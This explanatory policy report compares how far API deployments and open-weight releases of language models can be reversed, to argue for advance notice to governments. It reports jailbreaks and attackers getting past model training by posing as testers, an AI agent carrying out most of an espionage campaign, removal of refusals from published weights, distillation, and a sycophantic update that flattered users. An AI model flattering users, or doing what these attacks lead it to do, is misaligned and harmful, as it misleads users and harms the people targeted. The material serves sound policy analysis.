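# Why advance notice matters more for open-weight releases than for API deployments

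## What do advance notice, API deployment and open-weight release mean?

In AI policy, advance notice means telling a government about a new model before its release. Developers release models in two main ways. In an API (application programming interface) deployment, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send it requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download them.

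Notice arguably matters more for open-weight releases because developers can do less about dangers they discover afterwards. They can restrict a hosted model or switch it off, but they cannot collect the copies of a model whose weights they have published. More of the work to address a danger therefore has to happen before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, and a government can take part only if it knows that the release is coming.

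### Weights, inference and safeguards

A language model is a fixed mathematical structure containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer's code processes a very large body of data and adjusts the weights. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

*Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, breaks AI systems into components and traces how they process a request. Operational controls, such as a safety filter, handle the request first. The inference code then applies the weights to the request together with a system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's tone and limits. The system produces an answer, along with usage logs and audit trails. An open-weight release includes the weights and usually the code to run them, but not the provider's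 filters or logs.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that this takes little money or effort once the weights are available.

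Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters, account checks, request limits and people who read the logs. A downloaded copy has only the safeguards in the weights, and its holder can train those away. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the developer Thinking Machines draws this conclusion about its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and declines to count refusals as a durable safeguard.

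Many people call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most publicly released models come without their training code or data, and some have restrictive licences. For example, Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and it prohibits certain uses. Such licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. Revoking a licence may give the developer a legal claim, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

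### From internal use to full download

There are several options between keeping a model secret and offering it as a free download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, with a separate level for customers who fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. The table draws on both scales and adds who controls what.

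| Release mode | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted application, such as a chatbot | The developer | The developer | The developer, for one user or for all |
| API | The developer | The developer; customers build products around it | The developer, for one customer or for all |
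| API with fine-tuning | The developer | The developer; customers train variants on its servers | The developer, variants included |
| Gated download | The developer and approved recipients | Every recipient | Each recipient, for its own copy |
| Public download (open weights) | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Full release of weights, code and data | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, who can also try to repeat the training | Each holder, for its own copy |

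The boundary that matters for the argument about notice is between fine-tuning through an API and gated download, because in a gated download a copy of the weights leaves the developer's machines. This boundary does not match the everyday sense of "open" and "closed" very well. Hosted fine-tuning is fairly open in use, since customers bring their own data and training methods. But the provider can still monitor them and revoke their access, as Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, emphasises. Gated download looks more cautious because the developer picks the recipients, but Solaiman judged it unreliable as a technical barrier, since recipients can pass the weights on.

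Developers can also move along the range over time, which is called staged release. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a more recent pattern, in which the developer begins with an API for trusted partners or the public and publishes the weights later if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The developer can reverse every stage except publishing the weights. It may also lose control of the timing. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

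Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. People without the hardware can rent it, or use a copy that another company serves through its own API. In *Responsibility follows control*, the software developer Buytaert (2026) describes an unbundling of control, in which one organisation trains the model, a repository such as Hugging Face distributes it, another team fine-tunes it, and a fourth builds it into a product and decides which data and tools it can reach. None of them can withdraw the model itself, only its own contribution.

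### Notice, access, waiting periods and vetoes

Proposals for "notification" or "pre-release review" often run together four things that give a government quite different powers.

With advance notice, the government learns that a model is coming, when, and whatever else the developer must or chooses to report. It can then ask questions, warn its agencies and start preparing, but notice alone doesn't let it check what the developer has said. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies would first notify the government of planned training runs for the most capable models. Regulators could later demand a risk assessment, and eventually a run might need their approval. The proposal concerns training, but the same sequence works for release.

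Access lets the government, or testers it chooses, examine the model directly. How much they can learn depends on whether they may only send requests or may also fine-tune the model and inspect its weights. Pre-release review, meaning testing by or for a government before release, requires notice and access but not the power to forbid release.

A waiting period is a set time after giving notice during which the developer may not release the model. Without one, a developer could give notice the evening before a launch. The wait gives testers time to finish and the government time to act on what they find, for example by helping the operators of vulnerable systems repair them. When the period ends, the developer may release the model regardless of the test results.

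A veto is the power to stop the release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses it as approval regulation, a licensing system that could apply to training, to the publication of weights or to API access. The paper bases this system on the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. According to Buytaert, blocking the release of an open-weight model means keeping the developer from publishing the weights; for a closed model, it could mean keeping the provider from offering access. A government can also act after a hosted model has been released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that a US Commerce Department export directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide.

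The current US scheme shows why notice, access, a compulsory wait and a veto need to be distinguished. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Thirty days is the maximum period of access, not a minimum wait, so a developer could offer one week and stay within the wording. The period also comes before release to partners, which may happen well before any public launch. Nothing in this part of the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. On paper, then, the government gets notice and access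 from developers who volunteer them, but it can neither compel a wait nor veto a release.

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as de facto licensing. A government with other powers over a developer can use a request for access much like a veto, whatever the framework says. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when developers need only give the government access and when they need its permission. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) does report that the framework exempts open-weight models from US companies.

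### What open weights are good for

Rules that delay or prevent open-weight releases have a downside, because people use downloadable models for tasks that hosted models do badly or not at all.

The clearest benefit of open weights is privacy, because a user who runs a model on their own machine does not have to send sensitive records to another company's server. Organisations can also train the model on proprietary data and run it on infrastructure they control. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that this gives them more say over hosting and costs than most closed models allow. And because released weights cannot be recalled, no provider can take the model away from a business that depends on it.

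Adaptation matters most to people who cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Adaptation happens on a large scale. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025.

Outside researchers also learn things from weights, including about safety, that they could not learn through an API. Thinking Machines says open weights let researchers discover how shallow refusals are. For example, researchers found that they could remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal activity. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find its flaws, though Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed.

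In July 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights also create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, lower costs and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or hosting and would gain from wider use of such models. But MacCarthy, who wants the government to review open-weight models, also thinks that they promote competition. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with much of the letter. He disagrees with the signatories about security. They expect openness to help defenders, but he thinks it at least as likely that wide access to powerful capabilities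 will favour attackers, especially in biology, where a defence against a new virus can take years to develop.

The economic benefits are hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specifically of open-weight models, so they reasoned by analogy from open-source software and open science, where the estimated gains are substantial. The analogy is plausible, but it does not provide an estimate of the cost of delaying a particular model's release by a month.

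### Three claims that need different evidence

The argument for earlier notice rests on three claims. The factual claim concerns what developers and governments can undo after each kind of release, and evidence about shutdowns, copies and updates can settle most of it. The value claim is that a period of notice gives more protection before an open-weight release than before an API deployment. That depends on whether testers can find the danger in time, whether anyone can act on the finding, and whether the same capability is already available elsewhere. The policy claim is that rules should therefore treat the two kinds of release differently, which also depends on the benefits of open weights and the burden on developers.

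People can agree that developers lose control of a model's weights on release and still disagree about the rules, as they did in July 2026. Microsoft and the other signatories concede this loss of control but oppose premature restrictions on open models. Amodei also concedes it, and wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Buytaert accepts that the release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment anyone has meaningful control over it, but he would still allow publication by default. He would have a government block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

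## What can be undone after a model is launched through an API?

A provider that hosts a model can change how customers use it at any time after launch. From mildest to most severe, it can monitor conversations, ban accounts, add filters, limit the number of requests, restrict which customers are eligible, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. In documented cases, these steps have taken from a few hours to several weeks.

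### From monitoring to rollback

A provider has to notice a problem before it can respond, so monitoring comes first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the company's system prompts the same model to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier classified as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. It has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both systems overlooked. And because the assessment happens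 after the model has answered, it is more useful for catching repeat offenders than for preventing a first offence.

An API provider can ban one account without interrupting service for other users. In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspected state-sponsored attackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. The attackers had got past the model's training by posing as security testers and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless individually, and the model carried out most of the operation on its own. Anthropic's report on the case, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), describes a ten-day investigation in which the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

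Filters act earlier, during the conversation. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A provider can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, but making a good replacement takes time. To let more harmless biology questions through, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

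A provider can tighten rate limits by changing a setting. Rate limits slow down anyone who needs a very large number of requests, but do little against someone who needs only one good answer. A provider can be more selective by limiting who may use the model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to chosen defenders of computer systems from the start, and OpenAI, at the government's request, first gave GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers. Tightening eligibility after a launch is harder, because the provider must already know enough about its customers to decide which of them should keep access.

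A rollback replaces the current version with the previous one. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT application. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday as a stopgap, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. Formal tests before launch had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI reversed the update without being ordered to, and users lost very little because the older version was ready to use.

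### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Withdrawing a model is the most severe step. The clearest example, which began as a narrower measure, involves Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

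According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once.

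Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

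Formally, this restricted only who was eligible to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone within hours of the letter, while its other models stayed available. If the company had been able to verify nationality, American customers could have kept their access.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'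 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem and said it had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the technique had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was switched off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. The comparison is weaker evidence about what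 a more persistent attacker might have extracted with the same technique. Anthropic responds that the technique only got through requests in a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic complied, so the government got the models switched off without having to defend its authority. That authority is doubtful, because export controls govern the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and Commerce had never applied them to people's use of an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of these laws.

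The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, and finds its legal basis an odd fit for its scope. The department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

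It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends Fable 5 a prompt. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but an API customer receives only the model's answer, not its weights, code or design. The department's precedents also suggest that answering a prompt is not an export. It has classified cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to a release. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its members evidently thought that existing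 law did not already do so.

Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that giving customers access to a model is equivalent to giving them the technology if they can copy its abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train a model of their own. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop a cyber weapon. That would avoid the problem of what counts as a release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models and did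 not mention particular outputs.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had read the letter, thought it a considerable stretch to treat a prompt and its answer as a release. Its reasoning is more persuasive because it deals with the provisions that Commerce cited. No court decided the point in this case. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). The suit ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

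Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that if Commerce can regulate remote access under its present powers, it could regulate a wide range of dealings with foreigners that export controls have historically left alone. The department has since issued a rule on remote access to hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Because this rule applies to the chips in the data centre, it does not settle whether a person who sends a prompt to a model has received an export.

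### How access came back

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the negotiations with "significant progress" and noted the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the worldwide outage at 18 days for both models. That is correct to within a day for Fable 5, but some Mythos 5 users regained access after two weeks.

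In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to fully explain the government's change of mind. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals, the subject of the order.

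When the dispute over the model already on the market ended, Anthropic also published a set of commitments, without saying whether the government had required them. It will give officials earlier pre-launch access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also notify officials of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing.

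The company blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would help a provider choose between a new filter and a shutdown. The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would have scored close to the bottom on the first criterion.

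### What a withdrawal cannot reach

Switching off a model stops new requests but doesn't undo what happened earlier. The espionage group had entered several networks before Anthropic banned its accounts, and Fable 5 was open to the public for three days before the directive. Any working exploit a user obtained in that time is still on their computer. Faster detection would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since an attacker may need only one answer.

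Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can preserve more than single answers. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copy trained on such data is usually partial, and training it takes time and money. But its developer controls it, and withdrawing the original doesn't affect it. A model hosted for only a few days can therefore permanently pass on some of its abilities.

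The same campaigns relied on resold access. Proxy services open many accounts with a developer and sell access to customers whom the developer has barred or never meant to serve. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing the banned ones. Resale makes bans and eligibility rules mostly ineffective, but a full withdrawal still cuts off resellers because their requests must reach servers run by the developer or by a cloud company that hosts the model on its behalf.

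If someone steals the weights, every measure on the list fails, because the hosted model is then in much the same position as one whose weights were published. How reversible an API launch is therefore depends on how well the provider guards its servers, so a government that receives notice of a hosted model has reason to ask about server security too.

Suspending a model also disrupts the customers who depend on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool and automated process that might call the suspended models, including indirectly through another vendor, and to disable or reroute it. Switching to Opus 4.8 kept these systems running, but a company might first have to check the substitute against its contracts, its data-handling rules and its sector's regulations. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the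 Frontier* observes that people in allied countries learned they could lose a leading model overnight if the US government wished it.

The day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its own system as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, interpret these announcements as responses to the shutdown. The shutdown may explain the timing and the sales pitch, but work on the models must have begun before the directive. Their larger point, that each sudden withdrawal gives customers a reason to prefer open weights, is more convincing. R Street Institute reports that within weeks security researchers found GLM-5.2 close to leading US models at discovering vulnerabilities, while hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how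 to remove its safety controls. If a government often shut down hosted models, it could end up moving users to models it cannot shut down.

These drawbacks make providers and governments slower to act, and they are a better guide to how reversible a launch is than the time it takes to switch off a server. Anthropic needed only hours to withdraw Fable 5 once it had decided to, but by the government's account it had already refused a request to fix the model or pull it. The provider of a hosted model can still fix a flaw found after launch. Thousands of hours of testing had missed the technique that Amazon's researchers found within days of the launch, but Anthropic was able to take the model down, train a filter against that technique and put the model back with the filter applied to every customer at once.

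## What can be undone after a model's weights are published?

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own download page, stop hosting the model and release a corrected version, but it cannot change or disable copies that others have made. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all of a host's powers over it, including monitoring and revoking access.

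Sites that host the files, companies that rent out computers, governments and courts can still make a published model harder to find, more expensive to run or riskier to misuse.

### Copies, altered versions and private use

Popular models spread quickly. For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open language models from the day of release on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

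| Model | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million |

These figures do not measure how many people hold a copy. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the total. But a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees, and the figures exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. The exact number hardly matters for a recall, since any holder can upload the model again.

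Many people upload altered versions as well. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, which have been altered to remove their trained-in refusals. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and another 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the people who altered models also repackaged them, and some repackagers take requests from the public. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 altered models, which others turned into roughly 1,800 further copies. If Hugging Face deleted that account, most of its work would remain available from people who may never have been in contact with it.

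The counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. They are also counts of pages on the site, and several pages may hold the same model. But a separate search found a similar scale. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. The site had flagged about one in six of these uncensored models as violating its content policy.

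There is less evidence on how soon an altered version follows a particular release. MacCarthy notes that removing a model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. 10a Labs measured how many altered models were produced each month, but not the delay after individual releases. Output rose from about 89 altered models a month to about 338 after a new tool automated most of the work in November 2025. One user of the tool altered models from 72 families in 79 days. With that many people looking for new models to alter, a prominent release is unlikely to stay unaltered for long.

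Most people who use an altered model need no technical skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with the resources of an AI company. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. This assessment comes partly from inside the industry, since Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

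Someone who runs a published model on their own machine leaves no logs with the developer, so the developer cannot see misuse, ban the person responsible or warn a victim, as Anthropic did in the espionage case. The developer can publish a fix, but it protects only those who install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old version. Developers can try to mark the weights so that investigators can trace an altered copy to its source. Tse and colleagues think such marks are worth having because they make anonymous misuse harder, though a determined person can defeat them.

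### Three attempts to take weights back

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model when the weights leaked. In February 2023 it announced the model and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to download the files through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no central site holds it. Later that month Meta sent the software site GitHub a copyright notice against a tool that fetched the leaked weights. GitHub took the tool down, but the files kept circulating through BitTorrent. By then programmers had adapted the model to run on laptops, and researchers were training their own versions. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

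In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, then took the weights down within about a day, saying it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that the company required before a release. Users who had already saved the files reposted them on Hugging Face. Commercial services also kept offering the largest version to paying customers. They were entitled to because the team had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives irrevocable permission to copy and redistribute.

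Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that turns text into realistic speech with several speakers, in August 2025. In early September it disabled the code repository, saying it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. It also withdrew the larger of the two published models but left the smaller one on its Hugging Face page. Users who had kept copies of the code and the larger model shared them again. When Microsoft later reopened the repository, it left out the text-to-speech code.

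Meta acted against a tool for fetching the leaked files and Microsoft took down its own files, but all three models stayed available elsewhere. The developers acted alone, no government ordered any deletions, and the large hosting sites faced no penalty for carrying the copies. Microsoft also had few legal grounds to object, because it had used permissive licences. The cases therefore show that a developer cannot recall weights by itself, but they are weaker evidence of what a state could achieve by putting pressure on every mainstream service at once.

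### Hosting sites and inference providers

Hosting sites are the most obvious place to apply such pressure, because a few of the many people who alter models supply a large share of them. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of repackaged copies. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs reports that further copies of its 936 copies remain elsewhere, but does not count them.

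Even an incomplete removal can reduce use, because most people take what is easy to get. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that were built on uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them referred to Ollama, a tool that installs a model with a single command, while only 14% referred to direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications multiplied in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, months before the surge in altered models being produced. This is a correlation, and both the new applications and Ollama's progress might reflect growing interest in AI generally. Still, it suggests that a few popular tools influence how widely people use these models, and the companies behind those tools can be identified and contacted.

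*Inference providers*, companies that run published models on their own servers and sell access, have more control than hosting sites. They have almost all the powers of a closed developer over their own customers, and can apply filters, ban users and withdraw a model. Many people use large open models this way. Lambert and Brand report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing in December 2025 to 27.2% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, by January 2026, without comparable download numbers. (The data cover only the ten most used open models each month.) A government that wanted to reduce the model's use quickly could have affected much of it by instructing a few providers.

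Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers should drop export controls that fail in their aims and recognise that the firms providing access to models are often well placed to control it. Not all of these firms want to do so. Venice.ai, a commercial service, paid for an uncensored version of a model from the French developer Mistral and sells access to it, and community accounts have published 73 repackaged copies. A regulator could order Venice.ai to stop selling access, but the copies would be harder to deal with. A customer turned away by one provider can go to another, possibly abroad, or run the model at home.

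### The hardware that large models need

Running a model at home is not always practical, because the computer has to hold the model's weights in memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. A small model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. GPT-OSS 120B takes about 60 gigabytes, which one data-centre chip can hold. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). At the same compression, it needs 1,400 gigabytes, or 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, just to hold its weights.

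Publishing the weights of the largest models doesn't remove the practical barrier to using them. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But this barrier hardly affects most of what people download. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and 10a Labs found that makers of altered versions also concentrate on small models.

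The barrier is lower than the price of 18 chips suggests, since anyone can rent them by the hour. A cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, though it could check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but the rules never took effect. Anyone willing to wait longer for output can also run a big model on cheaper equipment. Someone who saves a copy of Kimi K3 now can run it on whatever hardware is affordable in five years, so the barrier mostly delays use.

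Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they target chokepoints, meaning things that the models' users cannot easily do without and that few companies supply. Model files no longer meet that test once they are public. Advanced chips and large data centres come much closer, and US controls already apply to them, including the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power.

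Such a rule can keep a Chinese company from renting the machines to run a very large model, whether or not the weights are public, but it does not stop an American criminal from running a model on a laptop. An article in Just Security makes a similar distinction. It says export controls have imposed real costs and delays in chipmaking equipment, but are unlikely to succeed where innovation spreads through open-weight releases and communities that adapt them.

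### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

MacCarthy would go further than chips and have the government ban models that fail a safety assessment, including open-weight ones. He addresses a common objection, quoting the AI reporter Tony Peng. Peng says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

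MacCarthy answers that a banned model would not necessarily be easy to get. A user would have to find the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would drive the model underground, and ordinary businesses would not use it there. He compares a ban with laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He sees the real gap as jurisdiction, because companies and customers abroad are largely beyond US law. He would try to close that gap by cooperating with other countries, above all China, and thinks China would have a reason to take part if companies had to comply with US safety rules to sell in the American market.

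His list of routes is too short. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, which works without a platform, and small models can run without the cloud. The comparison with guns is also weak, because someone has to manufacture each gun, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Abuse images are a better comparison because they are also files, and the law has kept them off mainstream services without eliminating them. But police can usually recognise an illegal image, whereas an altered and renamed model may be hard to identify.

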